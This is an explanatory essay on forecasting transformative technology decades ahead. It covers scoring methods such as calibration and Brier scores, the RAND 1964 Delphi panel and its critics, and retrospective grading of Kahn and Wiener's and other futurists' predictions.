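# Forecasting transformative technology forty years ahead: methods, expert confidence and track record

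## What a forty-year forecast claims and how it can be scored

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines, materials and techniques people will invent, when they will invent them, how well these will perform and how fast they will spread. Governments and firms use it to plan research, weapons and investment. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), it became a structured discipline only after the Second World War, and its modern form arguably begins with *Toward New Horizons*, a survey that a committee under Theodore von Kármán prepared for the US Army Air Forces in 1945.

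Some technology forecasts have a very long horizon, which is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. Since the 1960s, expert panels, government agencies, science fiction writers and AI researchers have tried to predict which technologies would transform the world within about forty years. Many of their dates have now passed. Whether they were right depends a good deal on exactly what they claimed and how the forecasts are scored.

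### How large a change

The usual standard for calling a technology transformative is the industrial revolution. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. By the same standard, any technology is transformative if it would change the economy and daily life on the scale of the industrial revolution. Everyday use of the word suggests a much smaller change. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker for which Karnofsky was writing, published a separate note to stress how extreme a change it meant and how far this differs from ordinary talk of a "4th industrial revolution".

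Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, sort the looser uses of "transformative" by the size of the change. Nuclear weapons permanently changed war and diplomacy but not most of the economy. Electricity had a much broader effect and is a standard example of what economists call a general purpose technology, which starts with much room for improvement and ends up with many uses and many side effects in other industries. In their account, even electricity did not by itself change the nature of civilisation as farming and industrialisation did. When they plot world output and war-making capacity over four thousand years, both lines bend sharply upward at the industrial revolution, and no other single wave of technology had so broad an effect.

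History holds perhaps two events of this size, so nearly all the evidence about forecasting comes from smaller technologies. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone date the industrial revolution in Britain from the mid-18th to the mid-19th century, about a hundred years. Anyone who expects a change of that size within forty years is therefore also predicting that it will happen faster than the industrial revolution did.

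Some recent surveys use a scale rather than a single threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel rated the likely impact of AI in 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which places credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10.

### Possible, demonstrated, affordable, widespread

"Solar electricity within forty years" could mean any of four things, which can be decades apart: that the technology is possible at all, that somebody will make it work in a laboratory, that people will be able to afford it, or that it will be in wide use.

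*How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) gives the dates for solar cells. Experimenters established the photovoltaic effect in selenium in the late 1870s. Bell Laboratories built a practical silicon cell in 1954. The first commercial units fed the German grid in 1991, and solar power came into wide use in Germany in 2009. Suppose someone had predicted in 1954 that solar electricity would arrive by 1994. If "arrive" meant that a working cell could be built, the prediction was already true. If it meant that a product would be on the market, it came true three years early, and if it meant wide use, it missed by fifteen years.

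Affordability is harder to date, because subsidies or a small group of wealthy buyers can keep a product on the market when most people could never afford it. Gross and colleagues, for example, date the American car's market introduction to Ford's Model T in 1908, but household ownership did not reach a fifth of its later peak until 1954, partly because incomes had to rise far enough for families to buy a car.

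Gross and colleagues examined 13 innovations and found that the median time from first laboratory version to wide use was 32 years, ranging from 20 (flat-screen LCD televisions) to 69 (the car). For the four ways of generating electricity, the median was 43. They counted a technology as widely used once it reached 20% of its peak number in use or peak installed capacity. These figures probably understate how long new technology takes. The study deliberately left out inventions that failed, and it had to treat the current level of still-growing technologies as their peak, so further growth would make their date of wide use later.

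A larger study, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, found a similar span. It estimated an average lag of 41 years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country, across 31 technologies and up to 139 countries. The lag is much shorter for newer inventions, falling from 56 years for solar power to 6 for the internet and 2 for fourth-generation mobile networks. Some of this acceleration is surely real, but the figures overstate it. The study dates solar power from the laboratory cell of 1954, but dates fourth-generation networks from their commercial launch in 2009, when the research was already finished. Recent inventions also haven't existed long enough to show a long lag.

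### Where the forecasts come from

The simplest method is to ask one knowledgeable person, which is cheap but, as the National Research Council's committee notes, particularly exposed to that person's biases. Panels and surveys ask many people, and their organisers usually report a median year, by which the middle respondent thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and an interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the answers. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. This keeps a forceful member from swaying the rest, though critics say it also pushes people toward consensus and loses what the dissenters knew. RAND's 1964 panel is the best-known long-range example.

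Trend extrapolation extends a measured trend into the future, such as the growth of computing power under Moore's law or the fall of a product's cost as production grows. It works as long as the causes of the trend persist. A base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened before, and the hard part of using one is deciding which events are comparable. If 3 of 20 comparable inventions reached wide use within forty years, a forecaster might start at 15% for the next one and adjust from there.

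Models express the supposed causes as equations and compute a date. The committee considered the date itself less useful than how it changes with the assumptions, since nobody has a good theory of social and economic change to put into the equations. Planners also write scenarios, which are stories about alternative futures, but a scenario without a probability can't be scored.

### Keeping score

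The same committee argued that a forecast can succeed without being accurate, as long as people make better decisions with it than they would have without it. That is partly right, but someone deciding whether to act on a 70% chance of something by 2066 would also like to know how often similar forecasters' 70% predictions have come true.

The crudest measure is the hit rate, the share of a set of forecasts judged to have come true. If eight of ten come true, the hit rate is 80%, however confident the forecaster was. *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, the World Meteorological Organization's online guide to checking forecasts, uses the same term for the share of actual events that were forecast, which can cause confusion. In the guide's invented example, forecasters predict rain on 120 days in a year and get it on 82 of them, or 68%, which is the hit rate in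 the sense that applies to a list of predicted inventions. Rain fell on 105 days in all, so the hit rate in the guide's sense is 78%. A scorer can seldom calculate this second figure for a futurist's list, because it requires a full count of the important technologies that arrived but weren't on the list.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance each, perfect calibration means that eight happen, and a result of only five means the forecaster was overconfident. But ten is a small sample. Even if 80% is the right probability for each event and the events are independent, six or fewer will happen about 12% of the time.

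A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. If ten of twenty events happen, a forecaster who gave each one a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't identified which events were more likely. That takes discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. A forecaster can also discriminate but be poorly calibrated. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. It rained 7% of the time when the forecasters gave rain less than a 20% chance, and half the time when they gave it 80% or more. They could distinguish wet days from dry ones, but they were far too confident when they gave rain a high probability.

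The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

- A forecast at 90% that fails scores 0.9² = 0.81. Had it come true, it would have scored 0.01.
- Always saying 50% scores 0.25, whatever happens.
- Ten forecasts at 80% of which eight come true score (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16.

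(Brier's own version adds up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double these figures.)

Because the errors are squared, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the system with only zeros and ones is "fooling nobody but himself". Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if they say so, and 0.30 if they round up to 100% to sound decisive.

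A Brier score means little unless it is compared with the score of a forecaster who knows only the base rate. If one event in ten happens, a forecaster who says 10% every time scores 0.09, so a score of 0.12 on those questions is poor. On questions that come out yes half the time, the same method scores 0.25, so 0.16 is good. This comparison matters a great deal for long lists of predicted technologies, because most of them do not arrive on time.

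### Testing a forty-year forecast early

Readers can partly check a forty-year forecast well before the 2060s, because a probability over forty years implies probabilities over shorter spans.

Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 50% chance of arriving within forty years, with the same chance each year until it arrives. The yearly chance p then satisfies (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.5, so p is about 1.7%. The chance of arrival in the first ten years is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, or 16%, and in the first twenty it is 29%.

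Ten years without arrival is a weak test of a forecast for a single technology, since the forecast gave that outcome an 84% chance. It should still lower the forecaster's probability a little. With thirty years left and the same yearly chance, the probability of arrival by the original date falls from 50% to 41%. A forecaster who still says 50% for that date has implicitly raised the yearly chance to 2.3% and should have a reason for doing so.

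The test is stronger with many forecasts. If twenty unrelated technologies are each given a 50% chance of arriving within forty years, about three should arrive in the first decade, and the chance that none does is 3%. If all twenty depend on the same thing, such as cheap energy or one government's research budget, they count as far fewer than twenty forecasts and the test is much weaker.

The weak point is the assumption that the chance of arrival is the same every year. A technology that still needs three inventions and a new industry is much less likely to arrive in year two than in year thirty-two, so a forecaster can fairly say they expected an empty first decade. In that case, progress through the earlier stages of development is a better check. The four electricity technologies that Gross and colleagues studied took between 39 and 55 years to go from laboratory to wide use. A forecaster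 who predicts in 2026 that a new way of generating power will be in wide use by 2066 is therefore relying on a working laboratory version existing already or very soon. If none has appeared by 2036, the forecast can still come true only if the technology goes from laboratory to wide use faster than any of those four did.

### Why the old forecasts teach so little

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), written for Open Philanthropy, investigates what can be learned from forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. Those whose dates have passed ought to be the best evidence, but the report lists seven obstacles to learning from them. The first is vague wording, because although some old forecasts are precise enough to judge, many leave the reader to decide what would count as the forecast coming true.

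| Made in | Forecast | What a judge would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000 | The measurement |
| 1977 | Average US car at 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 | The measurement |
| 1980 | World population of 6.35 billion in 2000 | The count |
| 1964 | A central data store with "wide access", in use between 1971 and 1991 | Access for thousands of people, millions or billions? |
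| 1964 | "General immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000 | One universal vaccine, or several common ones? |
| 1964 | "Reliable" weather forecasts in use between 1972 and 1988 | How accurate is reliable? |
| 1964 | "High-IQ machines" by 2000 | Would a machine that passes IQ tests and does nothing else count? |

A vague forecast can still be scored if every reasonable reading of it gives the same result. Often different readings give different results, and then the hit rate depends on who is judging.

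Even a precisely worded forecast may be impossible to score, because the data can be missing. In 1967, a forecaster expected the United States to have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned to check the forecast found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

The third obstacle, the lack of stated confidence levels, is probably the most damaging because it can't be fixed later. A person whose forecasts come true half the time is very well calibrated if they were 50% sure of each one, but very badly calibrated if they were 90% sure. In most of the exercises Muehlhauser saw, forecasters either didn't indicate their confidence or used words such as "possibly" and "likely", which readers interpret as very different probabilities. The spread of a panel's answers is a poor substitute, because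 twenty experts who all name 1990 have an interquartile range of zero even if each of them was guessing.

Forecasts are also difficult to score because there is rarely a baseline to compare them with. Anyone can build a good record by predicting that world population will exceed five billion, or by giving a fair coin a 50% chance of heads. To know whether a set of forecasts was hard, one needs to know how a simple baseline did on the same questions, such as a straight line through past data or a poll of educated non-experts from the same year. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem in his experiments on political forecasting by fixing the possible answers in advance, so he knew what a random guesser would score. Long-range technology forecasts can seldom be scored this way.

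Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters had much reason to try to be accurate. Most exercises had no plan for checking the results, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent ones ever went back to check. Few were contests in which different forecasters or methods answered the same questions. This contributes to the sixth obstacle, which is that even where one group did better, the lack of a randomised design makes it hard to tell whether the cause was method, expertise or easier questions.

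The last obstacle is that the record of the 1960s may not be relevant to forecasts made today. Forecasters can now train their calibration, and they know from Tetlock's work that a base rate is usually the best place to start, so they may do better than that record suggests. But Muehlhauser's comparison also suggests that these improvements may help less with transformative technology. Tetlock's questions were chosen with great care to have clear answers and usable base rates, whereas the forecasts that Open Philanthropy's staff write in the course of their work are quick, often imprecise, and sometimes about events that have never happened before. Nearly all forecasts of transformative technology are about such unprecedented events.

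## The RAND expert panel of 1964

The RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, spent much of the 1950s and 1960s advising the US Air Force on plans whose effects would last for decades. Its staff had few ways of looking that far ahead. They could ask one brilliant person or put several experts in a room, where, as Gordon recalls in *The Delphi Method* (2016), nobody likes to back down in front of colleagues. In one in-house project, they looked for the best way to combine horse-racing handicappers' tips, which anyone can check within a day. Olaf Helmer, Nicholas Rescher, Norman Dalkey and others at RAND then designed the Delphi method to collect expert opinion without a meeting. They named it, as a joke, after the Greek oracle.

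*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes the first large Delphi study to be published. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 were on RAND's staff and 7 were RAND consultants. The outsiders included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, and Dennis Gabor, the inventor of holography. The respondents included 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, 12 economists and 5 writers. The breakdown by profession has no category for biologists or doctors, although many of the forecasts were medical.

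### Four questionnaires

Gordon and Helmer divided the respondents into six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, covering up to fifty years ahead. Each panel returned an average of 14.5 completed questionnaires per round.

The first questionnaire asked the science panel to list inventions and discoveries that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer condensed the replies into 49 items. At least one panelist had therefore already judged each item feasible, which probably biased the exercise toward optimism.

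In the second questionnaire, respondents divided 100 percentage points among time periods for each item, with the last period being "later than 2013" or never. Gordon and Helmer used each answer to work out the year by which that person gave the item a 50% chance of having happened. The median and quartiles of those years became the panel's forecast. Respondents already agreed reasonably well on ten of the 49 items. From the other 39, Gordon and Helmer picked 17 that they thought deserved more work.

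One of the 17 concerned the repair of inherited disease:

| Questionnaire | Wording | Median year | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Chemical control over heredity | 1993 | 1982–2033 |
| Third | Chemical control over hereditary defects through molecular engineering | 2000 | 1989–2015 |
| Fourth | The same, but only "some" defects, and only feasibility, whether or not people accept it | 2000 | 1990–2010 |

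The third questionnaire reported that most panelists expected this development but disagreed about when it would happen. Those who had given unusually early or late dates were asked to explain them. The fourth questionnaire included the doubters' reason: they thought doctors would have to intervene in the embryo, which nobody could reach, so gestation outside the womb would have to come first. The majority kept its view, and the interquartile range had narrowed from 51 years to 20 by the end.

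The range may have narrowed for reasons other than experts persuading one another. Gordon and Helmer conjectured that their sharper wording had helped, and the panel itself kept changing. Nearly half of those who took part in the science panel answered only one questionnaire, and fewer than a tenth answered all four. The median moved much further for another item, the widespread, socially accepted use of drugs to change personality. It started at 2050, moved to 2000 in the next round and finished at 1983. Pharmacology can hardly have changed much in the few months it took the median to shift by 67 years.

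### Fusion, clever machines and better brains

The science panel's median for controlled thermonuclear power, meaning electricity from nuclear fusion, was 1986, with quartiles of 1980 and 2000.

The automation panel's forecasts of machine intelligence show how much a date can depend on the question. Gordon and Helmer first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and at least a quarter of the answers amounted to "never". They then asked instead about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median moved decades earlier, to 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the last round they specified that "comprehends" meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams, and the median moved to 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000.

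Gordon and Helmer present this as a success for clear wording, and in one sense it was. But the panel had answered an easier question rather than become more optimistic about machines overtaking people. The qualification is missing from the summary of the world in 2000, which forecasts "sophisticated, high-IQ machines".

Two panels considered a direct link between brain and computer that would extend a person's intelligence. The science panel's median forecast was 2020, with quartiles of 1990 and never, while the automation panel's was 2010, with quartiles of 1985 and 2600. Gordon and Helmer list this among the cases where the rounds failed to produce agreement.

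Drugs that permanently raise intelligence were added to the science panel's list only in the third questionnaire, so the panel had less time to debate them. The published chart is ordered by median date and places them after the repair of hereditary defects and before the brain link, so their median fell between 2000 and 2020. The definition excluded dietary supplements and anything that sharpens the mind only temporarily, which rules out coffee and most current study aids.

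### How sure the panel was

Gordon and Helmer found that, on average, the interquartile range of the answers was about as long as the time from the present to the median year, and the median lay about a third of the way into that range. If the median is x years away, the quartiles therefore fall at about ⅔x and 1⅔x years from the present.

Respondents on several panels also gave the year by which they felt 90% confident that an event would have happened. For events with a 50% year of 2000 or earlier, the 90% year was typically 1.8 times as far away, with most ratios between 1.6 and 2.0.

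For fusion, the 50% year of 1986 was 22 years away, so the rules give:

- a lower quartile 22 × ⅔ ≈ 15 years ahead, in 1979
- an upper quartile 22 × 1⅔ ≈ 37 years ahead, in 2001
- a 90% year 22 × 1.8 ≈ 40 years ahead, in 2004.

The panel's actual quartiles for fusion, 1980 and 2000, are within a year of the calculated ones, so the spread contained almost no information specific to fusion. The respondents disagreed about as much on fusion as on anything else they expected to happen in 1986.

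The 90% year is a better guide to how sure the respondents were. It was only 1.8 times as far off as the 50% year, which implies considerable confidence. If fusion had the same chance of arriving every year, the ratio would be 3.3 and the 90% year would be 2037. For the 90% year to be 2004, the yearly chance has to grow as the work matures. If it starts at zero and rises in a straight line, the probability that fusion power still hasn't arrived t years after 1964 is 0.5 raised to the power (t/22)². That is 10% in 2004, matching the panel's rule, and 0.4% in 2026. Nobody on the panel drew this curve, and a respondent might well have allowed for an unforeseen obstacle that would flatten it. Still, a forecaster who accepts both the 50% and the 90% figure sees little chance of reaching the 2020s without fusion power.

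The panel on war was unusual in giving probabilities for fixed periods. In January 1964 its median estimate was a 10% chance of another major war within ten years and a 20% chance within 25. No such war had occurred by 1989, so the 20% forecast has a good Brier score of 0.04. A forecast of 2% would have scored better, but one event can't show whether 20% was the right probability.

### Forty and sixty years later

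Some of the forecasts were good. The space panel's chart puts a manned landing on the Moon between items with medians of 1968 and 1970, and Apollo 11 landed in 1969. The automation panel expected direct links from shops to banks to check credit and record purchases, now an ordinary card payment. Others came late or have not come at all. (In the table, a median given as a span lies somewhere within it.)

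| Forecast | Median year (interquartile range) | By 2004 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, effective fertility control, such as an oral contraceptive | 1970 (1970–1983) | Yes | Yes |
| Ultra-light synthetic materials | 1971 (1970–1978) | Yes | Yes |
| New organs by transplant or prosthesis | 1971–1975 | Yes | Yes |
| Central data store with wide access | 1975–1983 | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent base on the Moon | By 1984 | No | No |
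| Controlled fusion power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No | No |
| Regional weather control at acceptable cost | 1990 (1987–2000) | No | No |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | No | Yes |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 (1983–2000) | No | No |
| People on Mars | By 2000 | No | No |
| Repair of some hereditary defects | 2000 (1990–2010) | In trials | Yes |
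| Brain–computer link that extends intelligence | 2010 (1985–2600); 2020 (1990–never) | No | No |

Gordon later reviewed the forecasts and named 13 that were on target and 5 big misses, which would be a hit rate of 72%. But he named only 18 of the more than 130 items on the charts, called his own review cursory, and ignored the predicted dates. He also changed the wording of one forecast slightly in the panel's favor, listing the 1964 item "reliable weather forecasts" among the successes as "more reliable weather forecasts".

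A somewhat fairer test covers all twelve breakthroughs that the science panel expected by 1986. By the 1.8 rule, respondents were on average at least 90% sure that each would arrive by 2004, so about eleven should have arrived by then. Two clearly had not: fusion, and a reformed physics that clears up the confusion between quantum theory and relativity. A lenient judge would accept the other ten, which is close to what the panel's confidence implied. A strict judge would also reject reliable weather forecasts, automatic translation as it stood in 2004, and the socially accepted use of drugs to change personality. Only seven would then count, and the panel would look badly overconfident. The questions were too vague to determine which judge is right.

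Many of the misses were about dates. The machine that can take an IQ test arrived more than thirty years after the median date, well outside the interquartile range. Repair of hereditary defects is a near miss or a hit, depending on what "feasible" means. French doctors were treating infants with an inherited immune deficiency by about 2000, but regulators approved the first medicine based on CRISPR gene editing only in 2023. The doubters on the panel were right that it would take longer than most members thought, but they were wrong about the reason, because doctors didn't need to reach the embryo. They could take cells out of a patient, change them and put them back. Fusion also counts as a miss about dates for now, because experimenters have produced fusion energy in the laboratory but no power station runs on it.

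The panel misjudged which space projects governments would pay for. The last Apollo crew left the Moon in 1972 and nobody funded the next steps, though the engineers of 1964 may have been right that a Moon base was possible by 1984. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the space panel agreed remarkably closely about events in the next fifteen years, and attributed this to the firm timetable its members expected to keep. The respondents were in effect reporting a plan, which was followed only as far as the Moon landing, the part that was already funded.

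In a third group of misses, the panel may have been wrong about what is possible. General immunisation against bacterial and viral disease requires microbes to have enough in common for one approach to work against them. Weather control requires a way to steer regional weather systems at a worthwhile cost. Sixty years later, neither looks close, although neither has been proven impossible. The panel even gave a median date before 2100 for controlling gravity, and Gordon and Helmer recorded their surprise that the experts had not rejected the idea outright.

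The forecast of a brain link is harder to judge. Implants now let some paralysed people operate a computer, but none makes a healthy person more intelligent. Both median dates have passed, but at least a quarter of the science panel said it would never happen, which readers could see from the quartiles but not from the median alone.

The panel underestimated population growth, although this was supposed to be the easy subject because most of the people who would be alive in 1984 had already been born. Its median forecasts were 4.3 billion for 1984 and 5.1 billion for 2000, while the real figures were about 4.8 and 6.1 billion. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short look back published by RAND, points out that the panel expected 8 billion people by 2100, but there were already 7.8 billion in 2020. The members had deliberately gone below a simple extrapolation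 of past growth because they expected birth control to spread. It did, and growth slowed, but later than they thought. Gordon and Helmer had wondered in print whether the forecast would have stayed so optimistic if the panel had spent another round or two examining its reasons.

A hit rate also doesn't measure what a list of forecasts leaves out. The automation panel's second questionnaire includes personal, pocket-sized high-speed computers and a permanent phone number for each individual, so somebody on the panel had thought of something rather like a smartphone. Neither item appears among the 25 developments in the final report's chart, which does include household robots and a universal language.

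### The case against Delphi

Gordon and Helmer acknowledged several weaknesses in their study. Too many people dropped in and out, and two months between rounds was too long. Perhaps a majority of the questions were ambiguous, and some asked for the exact date of a change that could only be gradual. Well-informed answers were mixed with guesses, partly because panel members could also answer other panels' questions. The emphasis on medians worked against unusual views that might be right, and Gordon and Helmer admitted that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind them. They also accepted that no such exercise can anticipate a real surprise. One respondent told them that the next great breakthrough in behavioural science would be realising that nobody can predict the future, because it depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

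They defended the forecasts by arguing that planners have to guess anyway. Governments build schools, cities and weapons that last for decades, and each decision to build depends on somebody's picture of the future. An explicit guess from many informed people, with reasons, ought to be better than one person's unspoken guess.

The method spread quickly. Japan's government began using it for national technology surveys in 1971, and by 1974 there were hundreds of published studies. That year Sackman (1974) wrote *Delphi Assessment*, a scathing critique that also came from RAND and was funded by the Air Force. He reviewed about 150 Delphi studies and compared the method with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He found vague questions, snap judgements on complicated issues and no consistent definition of an expert. In many cases the answers of "experts" were indistinguishable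 from those of laymen. He thought that what organisers called consensus was largely group suggestion, because respondents could see the majority's answer and move towards it. His main criticism was that hardly any of the forecasts had been tied to outcomes that an outsider could check. Sackman recommended that companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until somebody had validated it experimentally.

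His critique has limits. He did not compare Delphi with alternatives such as scenarios or trend extrapolation, so he could not show that planners who gave it up would do better. He also described his conclusion that most Delphi results were probably invalid as suggested but not proven. However, his complaint about missing validation was true of the 1964 study, whose forecast dates mostly lay in the future.

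RAND had some experimental evidence in Delphi's favour. Dalkey, in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that answers usually converged over successive rounds, mainly between the first and second, and that accuracy also improved where the experimenters could check it. This is the best reply to Sackman, but it doesn't carry over easily to forecasts of 2000, because the experiments relied on information that could be readily verified. When a group estimates such a fact, some members may know more than others, so those who know less have good reason to move toward the group. If nobody knows the answer, moving toward the group still produces agreement, but that agreement doesn't reflect any knowledge of the answer.

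Another RAND experiment suggests that averaging forecasts helps but doesn't cure overconfidence. In *An Experiment in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Brown (1973) asked 31 people for probability distributions and scored them once the outcomes were known. Only four people, students of history, economics, counselling and opera, beat the group's consensus. But the true answers tended to fall in the tails of the distributions, which people had considered unlikely.

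The 1964 forecasts on which the panel agreed most closely were no more reliable than the others. By Gordon and Helmer's rule, an item with a median of 1990, such as regional weather control, should have had quartiles of about 1981 and 2007. Its actual quartiles were 1987 and 2000, a range half as wide as usual for events that far away, and the forecast failed. The range for general immunisation was also unusually narrow. When the organisers repeated questions, the interquartile range typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original length, but the outcomes give no evidence that the forecasts became correspondingly more accurate.

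*Should we trust the oracle?*, a 1977 paper, describes how researchers asked the contributors to a later Delphi forecast, from 1969, to review it. The forecasts had been over-optimistic, and many of the contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

Gordon eventually made a more modest claim for the method. He writes that a Delphi result represents the opinion of that group and doesn't predict what even another Delphi panel would say. Its value lies in the ideas and in the arguments for the extreme positions. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, similarly defends long-range forecasts by whether they separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. The 1964 panel managed this for the brain link, where its answers ranged from 1990 to never and a reader could see that nobody knew. It failed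 to do so for weather control, where its answers would have led a reader to think that the experts knew.

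## Futurists' lists: Kahn and Wiener, Asimov, Clarke, Heinlein and Kurzweil

The RAND panel gave a spread of dates for each forecast, but individual futurists mostly published lists of things they expected, sometimes with a year and rarely with a probability. Other people have since graded several of these lists, with very different results. Grades for the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions, including the grade he gave himself, range from 7% to 94%.

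### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Herman Kahn worked on nuclear strategy at RAND before he co-founded the Hudson Institute, a policy research group, in 1961. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which drew on five years of the institute's work and made Kahn the leading figure in futurology. The book lists one hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century, a horizon of 33 years.

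Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked the list once the century was over. Eight judges with experience in industrial and academic science graded every item independently on a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo", for a remarkable forecast that came true
2. "Okay", for a good forecast that came true
3. "Not Yet", for something that might still happen
4. "Oops", for a forecast that was simply wrong
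5. "What?", for a forecast that left the judge wondering what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking.

Albright averaged the eight grades and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. This rule is stricter than it looks, because a forecast that seven judges graded "Okay" and one graded "Not Yet" would average 2.125 and fail.

About 45 of the hundred forecasts passed. The four best-rated were cheap high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, pervasive business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers, and many uses for lasers. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for mining and power generation, and cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence. The judges differed greatly over how many forecasts had come true, and they disagreed most about loosely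 worded ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

Albright sorted the list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with no more than about 50% in any other field. If the nine fields were equal in size, the other eight averaged about 41%. He attributes the difference to trends in electronics that were already visible in 1967. Performance had been rising and costs falling for years, and forecasters who assumed that both would continue were right.

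Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, had noticed the same split in the same authors' forecasts, but his account suggests that extrapolation also caused the failures. He argues that anyone in 1966 who projected the recent pace of progress in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened, as the Hudson Institute did. By 1998 nobody was mining the oceans or living in undersea colonies, and shops without staff were technically feasible but customers didn't want them. Electronics was the only area where such a projection would have been too low. The two accounts are compatible, but together they make Albright's advice to look for sustained trends harder to follow, because several trends looked sustained in 1967 and only some lasted.

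### How sure were Kahn and Wiener?

In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) argues that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They introduced their list of a hundred innovations by saying that one could find a responsible opinion giving each item "a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive.

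The Brier score for that reading is easy to work out. Suppose they gave every item a 92.5% chance. The 45 that came true each score 0.075² = 0.0056, and the 55 that did not each score 0.925² = 0.856. The average is

(45 × 0.0056 + 55 × 0.856) / 100 ≈ 0.47,

which is nearly twice as bad as the 0.25 that anyone gets by always saying 50%. Muehlhauser compares them with untrained people answering general knowledge questions, who in older experiments were right 70 to 80% of the time when they claimed to be 90% sure.

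Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that 90 to 95% of the items had a great likelihood of arriving, with "great" meaning something like 65 to 90%. Muehlhauser finds this milder reading tempting because many of the items are so radical that it is hard to imagine anyone being nearly certain of them.

He rejects it because the book then gives a second list, of 25 "less likely but important possibilities", which Kahn and Wiener describe as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If the items on the second list are less likely than those on the first, and some of them reach 83%, then everything on the first list must be above 83%.

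This is good evidence but not proof. It assumes that the two lists' probabilities don't overlap at all, but Kahn and Wiener may have been writing quickly and meant only that the second list was less likely on average. If its items averaged 50%, an average of 75% for the first list would fit "substantially less likely" quite well. They also wrote in the same book that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, although Muehlhauser points out that it contains hundreds of statements that read most naturally as predictions.

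The choice of reading affects how overconfident they look, but not whether they were overconfident:

| Probability given to all hundred items | Expected to come true | Brier score with 45 hits |
|---|---|---|
| 92.5% (Muehlhauser's reading) | 92 or 93 | 0.47 |
| 83% (top of the "less likely" range) | 83 | 0.39 |
| 75% | 75 | 0.34 |
| 65% (bottom of the milder reading) | 65 | 0.29 |
| 45% (the actual hit rate) | 45 | 0.25 |

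Even if they had given each item a 65% chance, they would have done better by giving each 50%. If the items had been independent, a hundred forecasts at 65% would produce 45 hits or fewer well under once in ten thousand tries. But many of the items depended on the same research budgets and economic growth, which makes chance a more plausible explanation than that figure suggests.

Kahn and Wiener's score suffered mostly from their general level of confidence, and better discrimination between fields would have helped only a little. If they had known the eventual hit rates by field and given 80% to every item in computing and communication and 41% to everything else, their score would have been about 0.23, assuming nine fields of equal size. That is only slightly better than 0.25.

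### Three science fiction writers

Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, who both answered RAND's questionnaires, also wrote a lot of non-fiction about the future, as did Robert Heinlein. Science fiction readers call them the "Big Three". Karnofsky thinks AI could make this the most important century in history. A common objection is that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future, so nobody should act on such claims. In 2022 he used the three writers' forecasts to answer this objection in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He wanted forecasters who had thought about technology but had not become famous for being right. He remembered the phrase "Big Three", searched for it online and took the names that came up.

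This avoids the worst kind of cherry-picking, but perhaps not all of it, because a novelist whose imagined future soon looked silly may have been less likely to become one of the Big Three.

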